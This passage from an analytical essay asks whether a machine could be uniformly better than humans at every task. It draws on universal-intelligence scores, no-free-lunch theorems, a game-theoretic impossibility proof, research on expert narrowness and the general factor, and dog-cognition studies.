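Leike and Hutter also found a serious problem with the universal intelligence score, which is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter had noted that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any complexity, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But even ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. If a new language reversed the complexities in the table, making the third environment the simplest, Agent Y would lead 0.675 to 0.4125, even though neither agent's abilities had changed.

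Leike and Hutter prove that, for any policy a computer could follow, some choice of language puts its score as close as we like to the maximum. Even doing nothing can therefore count as almost the most intelligent policy. Another choice of language brings AIXI's score close to zero. Leike and Hutter regard the languages in their proofs as unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory way to define a natural one. Their result is a mathematical counterpart to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument that no weighting of goals and environments is the correct one.

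### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a related result about search algorithms, which look for a good option by trying one after another. Any two such algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if repeated tries of the same option aren't counted. An algorithm that does better than another on some problems must therefore do worse on average over the rest.

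For example, a searcher may open two of three drawers in a row, each of which either holds a coin or is empty. We compare two rules that both start with drawer 1. Under the cluster rule, the searcher assumes that coins lie close together, so she opens drawer 2 next if she found a coin and drawer 3 if she didn't. Under the contrary rule, she does the reverse. The table shows how many coins she finds under each rule in each of the eight possible arrangements, where 1 means a coin and 0 an empty drawer.

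| Drawers 1, 2, 3 | Cluster rule | Contrary rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The totals are equal because, over the whole list of arrangements, a searcher who opens the first drawer learns nothing about the other two. Whether the first is full or empty, drawers 2 and 3 are each full in half of the remaining cases. A searcher can learn from experience only if some arrangements are more likely than others.

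If the theorem described the real world, it would have absurd consequences. Scientists usually test methods on fresh data and use whichever did best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that over all possible problems, they would do equally well by choosing whichever did worst. A person's way of solving those problems would also be no better on average than picking at random. If this ruled out machines that are better than humans at solving problems, it would also rule out adults who are better at it than babies.

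As Wolpert and Macready say, real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. The cluster rule and the contrary rule tie over all eight arrangements of the drawers, but suppose the two in which full and empty drawers alternate, 0 1 0 and 1 0 1, never occur. The cluster rule then finds seven coins in the remaining six arrangements, and the contrary rule finds five. The cluster rule also never does worse in any of the six, so it is uniformly better over that set.

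Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state exactly when averages over a set of equally likely problems must be equal. The set must be "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling the values among the options in any of its problems gives a problem that is also in the set. The six remaining arrangements don't meet this condition, because moving the coin in 0 0 1 to the middle drawer gives 0 1 0, which we excluded. Igel and Toussaint report that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation.

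With more drawers, the full list of arrangements looks even less like the real world. A hundred drawers allow about 10^30 arrangements, and nearly all of them look as random as a series of coin tosses. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) describes the objection that the enormous set of all possible problems includes many "unnatural" ones that would never arise. Human tasks have much more structure. A child who was hungry at noon yesterday will probably be hungry at noon today, and both a teacher and a machine can learn from that.

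Wolpert cautions that to choose an algorithm, we need to know what structure problems have, not just that they have some. In a world of alternating coins, for example, the cluster rule would do worse than the contrary rule. The theorem is a good argument against expecting an algorithm to succeed without assumptions about the world, but it doesn't limit how well a machine with good assumptions can do.

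Goldfeder and colleagues cite the theorem in their case for specialised AI, and it does support the idea that an algorithm does well by fitting its problems. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* makes a similar point about its general agent, which does worse in a given environment than a policy built on a better estimate of that environment. But the theorem applies to both specialists and generalists, so specialists do no better than generalists when averaged over all problems.

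The theorem also leaves out the limits on time, memory and energy that make specialisation attractive. Wolpert and Macready count how many options an algorithm tries, and exclude measures such as running time. Their result therefore cannot show that a network has too little memory or energy to learn both chess and nursery teaching. That may well be true of a particular network, but showing it would take an experiment.

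A general system can also adapt to the problem. A system searching a hundred drawers for coins could open the first ten to see whether the coins cluster or alternate, then choose a suitable rule. It would do slightly worse than a specialist that knew the pattern from the start, but in both cases it could beat a person who searched at random.

Two algorithms with the same average performance can still differ greatly in reliability. Wolpert and Macready note that one may beat the other by a lot on a few problems and lose by only a little on many more. Someone who cared mainly about avoiding disasters would then have good reason to prefer the first.

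### A game the superhuman machine must lose

Mehmet Ismail, an economist at King's College London, proved an impossibility theorem about games between a person and a machine in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022). The theorem concerns two-player games in which both sides can see every move. The players swap roles so that neither benefits from going first. The games need not have a winner and a loser, and in many of them both players gain by cooperating.

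Ismail calls a machine superhuman if it meets three conditions. It must earn more than the human in at least one game and never earn less in any game. It must also be able to earn, in every game, at least as much as people earn on average when they play each other. This last condition excludes machines that out-earn the human only by making both sides worse off.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. If the first player stops at move 1, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. Stopping at move 2 gives them 1 and 4, stopping at move 3 gives them 4 and 3, and stopping at move 4 gives them 3 and 6. The total payoff grows with every move, but each player would rather stop than let the other stop on the next move.

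In a game of 20 moves, the second player gets 22 by stopping at move 20 and 21 by continuing, so a player who wants the higher payoff will stop. The first player can foresee this and should stop at move 19, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the first. Two players who both reason this way end the game at once, with payoffs of 2 and 1.

People do much better than that because they usually continue for a while. Ismail cites a review of centipede experiments in which the average stopping point for games of this type was never earlier than 40 per cent of the way through. In the 20-move game that is move 8, where the players have 17 between them, or 8.5 each. A machine that always stops at the first move earns only 2 when it goes first, so it fails the third condition.

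But a human who can read the machine's plan can exploit that willingness. Suppose the machine, playing first, intends to stop at move 11, which would give it 12 and the human 11. The human stops at move 10 and gets 12, and the machine gets 9. When they swap roles, the machine intends to stop at move 12, so the human stops at move 11 and gets 12, and the machine gets 11. Over the two games the human earns 24 and the machine 20, which breaks the condition that the machine must never earn less.

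The theorem has three assumptions about the human: they know the machine's strategy, they choose the best reply to it, and the machine cannot predict them. Ismail proves that these three assumptions and the existence of a superhuman machine cannot all hold together, although any three of the four can. For example, if the human cannot know the machine's strategy, they have to guess when it will stop and may guess wrong. Ismail accepts that a superhuman machine could then exist.

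The assumption that a person knows the machine's strategy is very strong. In an earlier version of the paper, Ismail (2022), *Political economy of superhuman AI*, it amounts to being allowed to read the machine's source code and copy its strategy. Anyone who could do that could tie with the best chess program over two games, one with each colour, by playing the moves the program would have chosen in the same position. We wouldn't conclude that this person was as good at chess as the program. The theorem compares a machine with a person who has the same machine to help, which is the hardest comparison for any AI to win. It does not rule out a machine surpassing people who have no such access.

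The game also shows how hard it is to say who did better when two players cooperate. A person who always stopped at the first opportunity would beat a cooperative machine by 2 to 1 when playing first and by 4 to 1 when playing second, without reading any code. But that person would earn only 6 from the two games, when 24 was available. Ismail assumes that people maximise their own earnings rather than their lead over the machine, so they would not play this way. For cooperative tasks such as negotiating or bringing up a child, how well things turn out is usually a better measure of skill than who gets more.

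### Tasks with a ceiling

Yudkowsky's definition makes an exception for tasks such as noughts and crosses, where a careful adult can always draw and so already performs as well as possible. Nim needs the same exception, because a simple calculation gives the winning move whenever one exists. If "better at everything" means strictly better at every task, these games alone make it impossible.

Checkers is less clear-cut. Ismail cites a 2007 proof by Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues that the game ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. A machine therefore cannot beat a perfect player, but it can beat players who make mistakes. It can be strictly better at checkers only if the human it is compared with plays imperfectly. Someone who may consult a computer with the full solution will never lose, but an unaided player might.

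Chance can also limit performance. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up in two fair coin tosses. The best guess is always one, which is right half the time. A superintelligence with the same information could do no better on average. Chaos also limits how well systems such as the weather can be predicted, though forecasters may still be well short of that limit.

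A ceiling on performance gives people no advantage over machines, because machines can reach it too. It only means that a machine can tie with, but not beat, a person who has reached it.

### The chance of being ahead in every domain

The earlier calculation with 50 domains assumed that they were independent. To see how much that matters, suppose a future machine has a 95 per cent chance of being ahead in each of 20 domains where people are below the ceiling. If the domains are independent, its chance of being ahead in all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

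If the domains are perfectly correlated instead, the machine is ahead in all of them or in none, and its chance of being ahead in all 20 stays at 95 per cent. Intermediate cases fall in between. For example, if there is an even chance that one common cause decides every domain and an even chance that the domains are independent, the figure is about 65 per cent.

The chance of being ahead in all 20 domains can also be lower than 36 per cent. Suppose a limit on the machine's capacity always leaves it behind in exactly one domain, and each domain is equally likely to be that one. The machine still has a 95 per cent chance of being ahead in any given domain, but no chance of being ahead in all of them.

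| How the domains are related | Chance of being ahead in all 20 |
|---|---|
| Always behind in exactly one | 0% |
| Independent | 36% |
| Even chance of a common cause or independence | 65% |
| Perfectly correlated | 95% |

In every row of the table, the machine is behind in one domain on average, but the rows differ in whether its failures tend to occur together or separately. Anyone who predicts that AI will be better than people at everything therefore needs evidence about how its weaknesses are related, not just how good it is in each domain. The lower rows are closer to the truth if a few causes, such as more computing power, improve every domain, as Scott Alexander argues, while the top row is closer if gaining skill in one domain reduces skill in another.

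The chance that a machine is ahead of humans in every domain falls as the number of domains grows. With 100 independent domains and a 95 per cent chance of being ahead in each, the chance of being ahead in all of them is only about 0.6 per cent. Splitting one domain into several parts may lower the chance much less, because a machine that is good at settling one kind of quarrel between children is probably good at settling others.

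### A definition that can be met

Uniform superiority, as defined earlier, avoids all these problems if we make the definition slightly more precise. We must specify the resources each side has, as well as the set of tasks and the comparator. On each task in the set, the machine's average performance must be at least as good as the comparator's, and on at least one task it must be better.

The set of tasks has to exclude environments that nobody will ever face, since otherwise Leike and Hutter's proof would apply. It should also be fixed before anyone tests the machine, so that nobody can add tasks because the machine fails them, or remove tasks for the same reason.

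A comparison between a human and a machine must state what resources each has, including time, energy, information and help from others, and whether the human may read the machine's code. Otherwise, the result can depend on an unstated assumption. For example, a machine might do better than a doctor when both have a week to study a case, but worse when both have a minute.

"At least as well" allows for tasks with a performance ceiling, and "on average" allows for luck, such as the fool's in the game with the $10 notes. This definition doesn't require the large margin that Good and Bostrom do, so a machine that tied with people at 19 tasks and narrowly beat them at one would meet it.

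Machines already meet the definition for some short lists of tasks. Ismail notes that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go, so it is uniformly superior to unaided human players over those three games. If we add nursery teaching to the list, AlphaZero no longer meets the definition.

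## Human experts and how far their ability carries over

People who doubt that a superintelligence would be better than humans at everything often point to human experts. The most capable people in one field are often ordinary in others. A brilliant professor, for example, may be unable to run a meeting. By the same reasoning, a machine far ahead of everyone in mathematics may be ordinary in other fields.

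How much we can infer about machines from human experts depends on why the experts are narrow. If skill in one domain helps little in another, a machine that learned only mathematics would be narrow for the same reason. But if experts are narrow because nobody has time to learn everything, the comparison is much weaker, since a machine may not be short of time. Calling experts "ordinary" outside their field can also mislead, because a mathematician who negotiates worse than any professional diplomat may still negotiate better than most people.

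### Skill that stays in its own field

Chess masters can remember almost everything on a board after a glance, but this ability seems to depend on the pieces being arranged as they would be in a real game. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. When the positions came from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master lost this advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

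According to Chase and Simon, a chess master can hold only about five items in short-term memory, like anyone else, but each item is a familiar group of four or five pieces. A random board contains few familiar groups.

That result came from only three players, and later work corrected it slightly. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, compared 13 experiments and found that the strongest players remembered random boards better than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, where the master did worst. The advantage was small, about one extra piece for every 400 points on the Elo scale, the chess rating system. On real positions, the same difference in rating meant about five extra pieces. Gobet and Simon suggest that masters know so many patterns that a few turn up on a random board by chance.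 They also reviewed the few studies of chess players' abilities outside chess, which had found no general superiority over non-players.

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) collects similar findings from other professions. Neurologists diagnosed cardiac cases poorly. Radiologists, whose work involves searching images for small abnormalities, were no better than other people at finding Waldo in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict how well they performed on a keyhole surgery simulator, though earlier practice on the same simulator did.

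These results are good evidence that skill often fails to carry over even to a neighbouring task. They don't show that, outside their field, experts do worse than other people. A neurologist who does poorly by a cardiologist's standard has still been to medical school, and would presumably diagnose a heart patient much better than a mathematician would.

### Failing to use what one knows

Even when people have the knowledge a problem requires, they may not notice that it applies. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) describes giving students a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Fewer than one student in ten found this solution without help.

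In one experiment, the students first memorised three stories. In one story, a general had to capture a fortress, but mines on every road would explode under a large force, so he divided his army into small groups and sent them along different roads to arrive together. When students were told that one of the stories might help with the puzzle, 11 of 12 solved it. Only three of 15 solved it without this hint, and Gick and Holyoak thought that probably only one of the three had noticed the connection. The two groups remembered the general's story equally well. In another experiment, students memorised only that story, and 41 per cent then solved the puzzle without a hint.

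The students were undergraduates with no special expertise, so the experiment doesn't measure how well experts apply their knowledge. It does suggest that people store what they learn together with the setting in which they learned it, because the students knew the solution from a story about war but didn't think of it when given a puzzle about medicine.

### When the rules change

Experts may also struggle when something changes within their own field. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play bridge against a computer under altered rules. Kilov cites the study as evidence that more expert players found it harder to adapt. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) adds that changes to the deep structure of the game disrupted the experts more than the novices, while changes to its appearance affected the novices more. The experts lost part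 of their large lead but still outperformed the novices in the altered game.

Bilalić and colleagues also object that bridge with new rules is a new game, in which nobody is an expert yet, so they tested chess players on ordinary chess. The players looked for the shortest win in a position with two solutions. The first was smothered mate, a pattern every serious player learns, which took five moves, and the second was less familiar but took only three. Every player saw the familiar solution first, then looked for something better.

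| Players | Number tested | Found the three-move win |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 6 |
| International masters | 6 | 3 |
| Masters | 11 | 2 |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 0 |

The experimenters then moved one piece so that smothered mate no longer worked. Everyone who had missed the three-move win now found it, so the familiar idea had kept them from noticing a better one that they were able to see. For masters and candidate masters, the effect equaled a drop of about three standard deviations in playing strength.

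Kilov emphasised in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (2021) that novices occasionally outperform experts in unfamiliar circumstances. As an example, his 2026 paper describes less experienced players solving chess problems of this kind when experts overlooked the solution. Bilalić and colleagues, however, found that players weaker than candidate masters also missed the shorter win, and that only grandmasters found it every time. Expertise did make good players inflexible, but further expertise largely removed that inflexibility.

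### The archipelago of experts

Kilov concludes that human intelligence consists mostly of separate, specialised skills. He is replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argued in 2025 that true intelligence does "more with less" by applying one idea to many problems, as physicists apply the inverse square law to both gravity and sound. Kilov accepts that people sometimes do this but thinks it is rare, and that an expert who seems flexible has usually seen so many cases that few are really new.

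He also argues that experts specialise because the harder a task is, the fewer good ways there are to do it. Magnus Carlsen could beat Kilov with any opening, but he would have to choose carefully against a player of his own strength. Similarly, a pocketknife is useful for many jobs, but a corkscrew opens wine better than any blade and is useless for almost anything else.

Kilov argues that if we call human experts intelligent, we should say the same of a machine built from millions of specialised modules. He calls such a machine an "archipelago of experts", with islands of great skill and little to connect them, and thinks it would count as general intelligence.

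Kilov's evidence supports the view that brilliance at mathematics is a poor reason to expect skill with small children, but a machine that is brilliant at mathematics could still have that skill. Kilov expects an archipelago of modules to be far better than humans in countless domains, because each module would be supreme in its own domain. If there were a module for every domain, the machine could be better than people at everything without any skill carrying over from one domain to another.

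The weak connections between islands could still cause trouble with tasks that draw on several kinds of knowledge. Suppose a talkative child at a nursery goes quiet because of an ear infection. A machine with an excellent medical module could fail as Gick and Holyoak's students did, by treating the silence as a behaviour problem and never using what it knew about ears. This weakness may be easier to repair than a lack of knowledge. A one-sentence hint raised the students' success from 3 in 15 to 11 in 12, so a machine would gain a lot from another module that was good at giving such hints.

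### The general factor

The experiments on expertise seem to conflict with one of the most reliable findings in psychology. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. For example, people who are good at maths are more likely to be good with words. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) describes the popular belief that they are probably not so good with words, which this finding contradicts.

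Spearman explained the pattern by a general factor, a single dimension on which people differ and which affects their scores on every test. Statisticians usually estimate its size by finding the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. This combination typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which also looks for such a factor in the benchmark scores of AI systems. If there are ten tests and every pair is equally correlated, a share of 40 per cent implies a correlation of 0.33 between any two tests, and 60 per cent implies 0.56. So people who are good at one thing clearly tend to be good at others, but someone can easily be good at one and mediocre at another.

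The general factor also helps predict how people do outside tests, including at school and in their adult finances. These predictions hold only on average, and people with the same score lead very different lives. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* (2023) describes a claim by some researchers that higher ability stops bringing benefits in creativity and academic achievement at an IQ of about 120, which roughly one person in 11 reaches. If that were right, a genius would have little advantage over a clever person in many parts of life, and which of them did better would depend on other qualities.

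The general factor also depends on which tests psychologists choose to give. These include vocabulary, number problems and spatial puzzles, but don't measure patience with a crying child or loyalty to a friend. The factor is therefore good evidence that mathematicians are not usually bad with words, but much weaker evidence about whether they make good parents.

### Whether abilities separate among the most able

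Spearman also suspected that the general factor matters less among able people, which would make their abilities more uneven. This would support the analogy with human experts, since experts are extremely able. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports a study that divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren into high and low scorers on a test of verbal reasoning. A single dimension accounted for 43.6 per cent of the variation in seven other tests among the low scorers, but only 36.2 per cent among the high scorers. If the seven tests were all equally correlated, the correlations would be about 0.34 for the low scorers and 0.26 for the high scorers. The high scorers' abilities were therefore less closely related, but those who did well on one test still tended to do well on the others.

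Other studies give less clear results. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* notes that a meta-analysis supported Spearman's suspicion, although only a little more than half of its studies did so directly. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages seven, nine and ten. The general factor was weaker in the more able half at every age, but most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

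Illness or boredom, rather than ability, may explain some of the effect. A child who is ill or bored will do badly on every test that day, which lowers the scores and makes them more alike. In *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, Sorjonen and Melin (2020) used simulation to show that such disturbances could produce the pattern Spearman predicted.

Almost none of this research includes people as exceptional as a great mathematician. *EEG Correlates of Verbal and Perceptual Reasoning* (2026) cites the psychologist Arthur Jensen's opinion that the general factor breaks down altogether around four standard deviations above the average. Only about one person in 32,000 is that far above average on a given ability, so even the Irish sample probably contained nobody at that level. Jensen may have been right, but testing his claim would require an enormous study.

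### How good a genius should be at something else

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. If two abilities are linearly related, a person's expected level in one, measured in standard deviations from the average, is their level in the other multiplied by the correlation. So if mathematical and verbal ability correlate at 0.6, people four standard deviations above average in mathematics should on average be 2.4 standard deviations above average in verbal ability (0.6 × 4).

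Individuals vary around this figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. The chance that our mathematician is worse than the average person with words is about one in 740, because that would mean falling three of these smaller standard deviations below expectation. The chance that the mathematician is at least four standard deviations above the population average with words, as well as in mathematics, is about 2 per cent.

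The table gives the same calculation for other correlations. The last row uses 0.72, which Scott Alexander cites as the correlation between verbal and math scores on the SAT.

| Correlation | Expected level in the second ability | People per 10,000 above that level | Chance of being below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1,150 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 82 | 0.1% |
| 0.72 | 2.88 | 20 | 0.002% |

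At a correlation of 0.6, the mathematician should be better with words than 99 per cent of people. Yet in a country of 50 million adults, about 410,000 would be better still, and many of them would be writers or lawyers with years of practice. The mathematician might seem ordinary beside them, which is probably how the analogy got its reputation. People who compare a genius with experts in another field forget how far above average those experts are.

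The expected figure would be lower if Spearman and Jensen were right about the most able. Suppose that mathematical and verbal ability rise together as before until someone is two standard deviations above average in mathematics, and that further mathematical talent brings no extra verbal ability. The mathematician's expected verbal ability would then be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations above average, which is still better than 88 per cent of people. We would expect a mathematical genius to have average verbal ability only if the two abilities were unrelated from the start, or if the further mathematical talent reduced verbal ability.

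### One lifetime or many copies

Tests of general ability mostly measure how well people handle problems that need little special training, while the experiments on expertise measure what people have learned over many years. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. A brilliant mathematician may be unable to diagnose heart disease because she has never studied it, even if she would have made an excellent cardiologist.

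Herbert Simon and William Chase estimated that it takes about ten years of intense practice to reach a high level of expertise. At that rate, someone could master five fields in a 50-year working life, if their skill in the earlier ones didn't fade. Mastering 20 would take 200 years. Human experts would therefore have to be narrow even if talent were completely general.

A machine need not have this limit. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, points out that people cannot easily transfer their skills to one another, so no one can have the skills of every specialist. Engineers could, at least in theory, give an AI all these skills by combining copies of a system trained in different fields. He argues that a single agent with all the abilities of the machines of 2020, which could already translate between hundreds of languages and win most games, would outperform any person on average across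 all possible domains, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole".

That is a claim about a higher average, and such an agent could still be worse than most adults at looking after a small child. But combining skills could also lead to uniform superiority. In the first table of scores, the column for the best human combines five different champions. A machine that copied the skills of all five would score 100 in every row, and would then need to improve in only one row to be uniformly superior over that list.

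Software can combine the skills of other software, but it cannot copy an expert nursery teacher's skills in the same way. If no machine has learned to run a nursery class well, combining every machine will not produce one that can. Yampolskiy's argument rules out lack of time as a reason for a superintelligence to be narrow, but not other reasons, such as a shortage of data about what good teachers do.

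Yampolskiy also claims that an agent able to choose among many algorithms would escape the no free lunch theorem. This seems to be a mistake, because a rule for choosing an algorithm is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too. The mistake only slightly weakens his argument, since the theorem averages over problems that nobody will ever face.

Machines can already take over part of an expert's skill. Kilov describes a 1998 chess tournament in which each player could consult a computer. Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary games a month earlier. He said the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. People and computers were still useful to each other in this tournament, but Yampolskiy expects that as AI improves, a human partner will add less and less and will eventually slow the machine down.

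### A visit from a stronger player

Yudkowsky makes fun of that kind of partnership in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a parable about a small-town chess player, Mr Humman. Humman believes he belongs to the top tier of chess players. Within that tier, he says, everyone has different strengths and weaknesses, so nobody is really better than anyone else. When an International Master, Mr Assi, visits the town, Humman gives himself a 40 per cent chance of beating him.

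A young woman called Tessa works out what rating this would require. The master's title implies a rating of about 2400, and a player needs about 2330 to have a 40 per cent chance against him. If Humman were a good club player, rated 1800, he could expect to score about 3 per cent. Assi beats him while playing two other people and editing an essay. Humman compliments Assi on his play, then proposes that they form a team so that each can make up for the other's weaknesses.

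Humman is right that no single number in a player's head determines every move. Tessa replies that a single number can still be useful. If we compared two players' likely moves in every position that might arise, the stronger player's move would usually be better, perhaps nine times out of ten. Humman may well understand some positions better than Assi, but that doesn't help him if he can't tell which positions they are or steer the game towards them.

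Readers who commented on the story disagreed about whether anyone reasons like Humman, and some improved on the story's argument. One referred to a 2020 paper by Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, which compares real games to spinning tops. The top is wide at middling levels of skill, where many styles beat one another in cycles, as in rock, paper, scissors. It narrows as play approaches perfection, because fewer such cycles remain. Another reader added that style rarely decides a game between two players picked at random, since one is usually much stronger. Style matters mainly when the players have similar ratings.

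The same kind of selection makes the best people in different fields look equal. We compare a great mathematician with a great negotiator because each is outstanding at something, so each is almost certain to be better than the other in one field and worse in the other field. If both are four standard deviations above average in their own field and, as in the earlier calculation, 2.4 above average in the other, neither is better at both.

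| | Mathematics | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Great mathematician | 4 | 2.4 |
| Great negotiator | 2.4 | 4 |
| Machine | 8 | 4.8 |

The machine in the last row has the same ratio between its two abilities as the mathematician and twice the gap, but it still beats both people at both things. Its figure for negotiation is only an illustration, because the correlation of 0.6 describes differences between people and might not hold for machines. A machine at 8 in mathematics and 3 in negotiation would lose to the negotiator at negotiation. The mixed strengths of human experts are consistent with both machines, so we can't use them to predict which one we will get.

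Yudkowsky's case is easier to make about chess than about life as a whole. Assi tells Humman that he must have a great many things to learn from Humman, though not about chess, whose possibilities "are not as wide as the Earth". Someone who is better at chess is usually better in most kinds of position, because they all call on the same few skills. The parable would apply to everything people do only if abilities such as negotiating, looking after children and mathematics were as closely related as the abilities needed in different chess positions. The general factor suggests that some mental abilities are related, but much more loosely, so Assi might still be very bad at teaching nursery children.

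## Dogs and other animals as an analogy

A great mathematician and a great negotiator differ far less from each other than either does from a dog. People who want to picture a mind far beyond ours therefore often compare humans with animals instead of with other humans. They say a superintelligence talking with us would be like one of us talking with a dog.

The comparison with dogs can support opposite conclusions. One is that we would have no hope of understanding a superintelligence, because a dog cannot follow what we say. The other is that a superintelligence would gain little from its intelligence, because nobody can have much of a conversation with a dog.

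### Two arguments about talking with a dog

The argument that we would be lost runs as follows:

1. A dog cannot understand most of what people know, such as why its owner goes to work.
2. A superintelligence would be as far ahead of us as we are of dogs.
3. Therefore, we could not understand most of what a superintelligence knows.

Anyone who accepts both premises should probably accept the conclusion, but the comparison with dogs is not evidence of how far ahead of us a machine would be. The conclusion is also about understanding, not performance. Humans can understand tax law and dogs can't, but a dog can still find hidden food faster than a human can. Similarly, we might be unable to follow a machine's number theory and still be better than it at running a nursery class.

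The argument that the machine would gain little is longer:

1. What two minds can achieve by talking depends on how much the weaker one can understand.
2. A dog understands no mathematics.
3. Therefore, a great mathematician has no advantage over other people in talking with a dog.
4. We would be to a superintelligence as the dog is to the mathematician.
5. Therefore, the machine's lead in mathematics would give it little advantage in talking with us.

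The claim about the mathematician is surely right, and it fits the evidence that expertise often fails to carry over to other fields. But a professional dog trainer does have an advantage over most owners. A dog's understanding limits what anyone can achieve with it, and most of us are well below that limit. So the argument shows that mathematical skill doesn't help, but it doesn't rule out other skills. A machine that had learned from millions of human conversations might have an advantage in dealing with people similar to the trainer's advantage with dogs.

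We are also much better at conversation than dogs. A person can follow an argument, a story or an offer of money next month, so a machine could achieve far more by talking with us than we can by talking to dogs.

The two conclusions are compatible. A machine could do number theory that no human can understand and still be no better than a sensible friend at talking to someone about a divorce.

### The dog and the bone

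Bostrom's 2014 book lists social manipulation among the powers a superintelligence might develop. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman are sceptical, as part of a wider argument that AI's biggest advantages will be in short-term work. They remark that anyone who has tried to persuade a dog to give up a bone, or a child to give up a toy, knows that greater intelligence has diminishing returns.

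One reader replied that people are still clearly better at getting a bone away from a dog than another dog would be, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. They can also plan ahead, for example by spending a few weeks swapping toys for treats to teach the dog to let go on command. Another dog can only growl or grab the bone, which works best if it is the bigger dog.

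Both the remark and the reply can be right. Suppose that another dog gets the bone in 20 attempts out of 100, an ordinary owner in 70 and a professional trainer in 95. The owner gets 50 more bones than the dog, and the trainer gets 25 more than the owner, but even the most intelligent mind could get only five more than the trainer. The returns diminish because the trainer is already close to the maximum. A machine that got the bone 96 times would still be better than every human. The remark is therefore a reasonable objection to the large margin that Good and Bostrom require, but not to the idea that a machine could be better than us in every domain.

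Another reader pointed out that arguing with a rock is even more futile than arguing with a dog, because only fairly complex things can be persuaded. By this reasoning, people should be easier to persuade with words than dogs are, and people have indeed been talked into joining cults and handing over their savings. Experiments are needed to find out how close the best human persuaders already are to the limit of what can be achieved with human listeners, and researchers have begun to test AI systems against them.

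### How much dogs understand

Experiments on word learning support the idea that a dog's understanding limits the conversation, but also show that this limit varies greatly from dog to dog. A border collie called Chaser, trained from puppyhood by her owner, the psychologist John Pilley, learned the names of more than a thousand toys, according to Scientific American's *Your Dog May Not Be a Genius, after All*. On television, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson put a doll of Charles Darwin, which Chaser had never seen, among her toys and asked her to find Darwin. She hesitated for a few seconds and then brought him the doll, presumably because she worked out that the unfamiliar name belonged to the unfamiliar toy.

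Most dogs can't do anything like this. *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)* is one of several papers to distinguish the few "gifted word learners" from typical dogs. It reports that randomly selected dogs fail to learn object names even after months of intensive training. In one sample, dogs that had learned no object names in four months did learn commands for actions.

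The gifted dogs learn quickly. In *Acquisition and long-term memory of object names*, Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2021) gave six of them six new toy names to learn in a week, and then 12 in another week. The dogs typically learned the names and still remembered them when tested one and two months later. In a follow-up, *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them*, Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza (2024) tested five gifted dogs on 12 names after two years, and each remembered between three and nine.

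Pilley got far more out of talking with a dog than most owners do, but the same effort would probably have failed with a typical dog. Even Chaser's thousand names allowed only a very limited kind of conversation, in which she could fetch a toy by name but couldn't discuss a topic.

Dogs are not especially clever animals. *In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) compared research on dogs with research on wolves, cats, spotted hyenas, chimpanzees, dolphins, horses and pigeons, and found "no current case for canine exceptionalism". Dogs learn simple associations much as other vertebrates do. They show little insight into physical problems, such as pulling a string to get the treat tied to its end. They are good at using human gestures as clues, but according to Scientific American, bottlenose dolphins and grey seals are the best at following hand signals.

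Lea and Osthaus compared dogs with other animals, not with people, and did not try to rank species on a single scale of intelligence. Their review therefore gives no reason to think dogs are a misleading choice for the analogy, but it doesn't show that people are better than dogs at everything.

### Where animals do better than people

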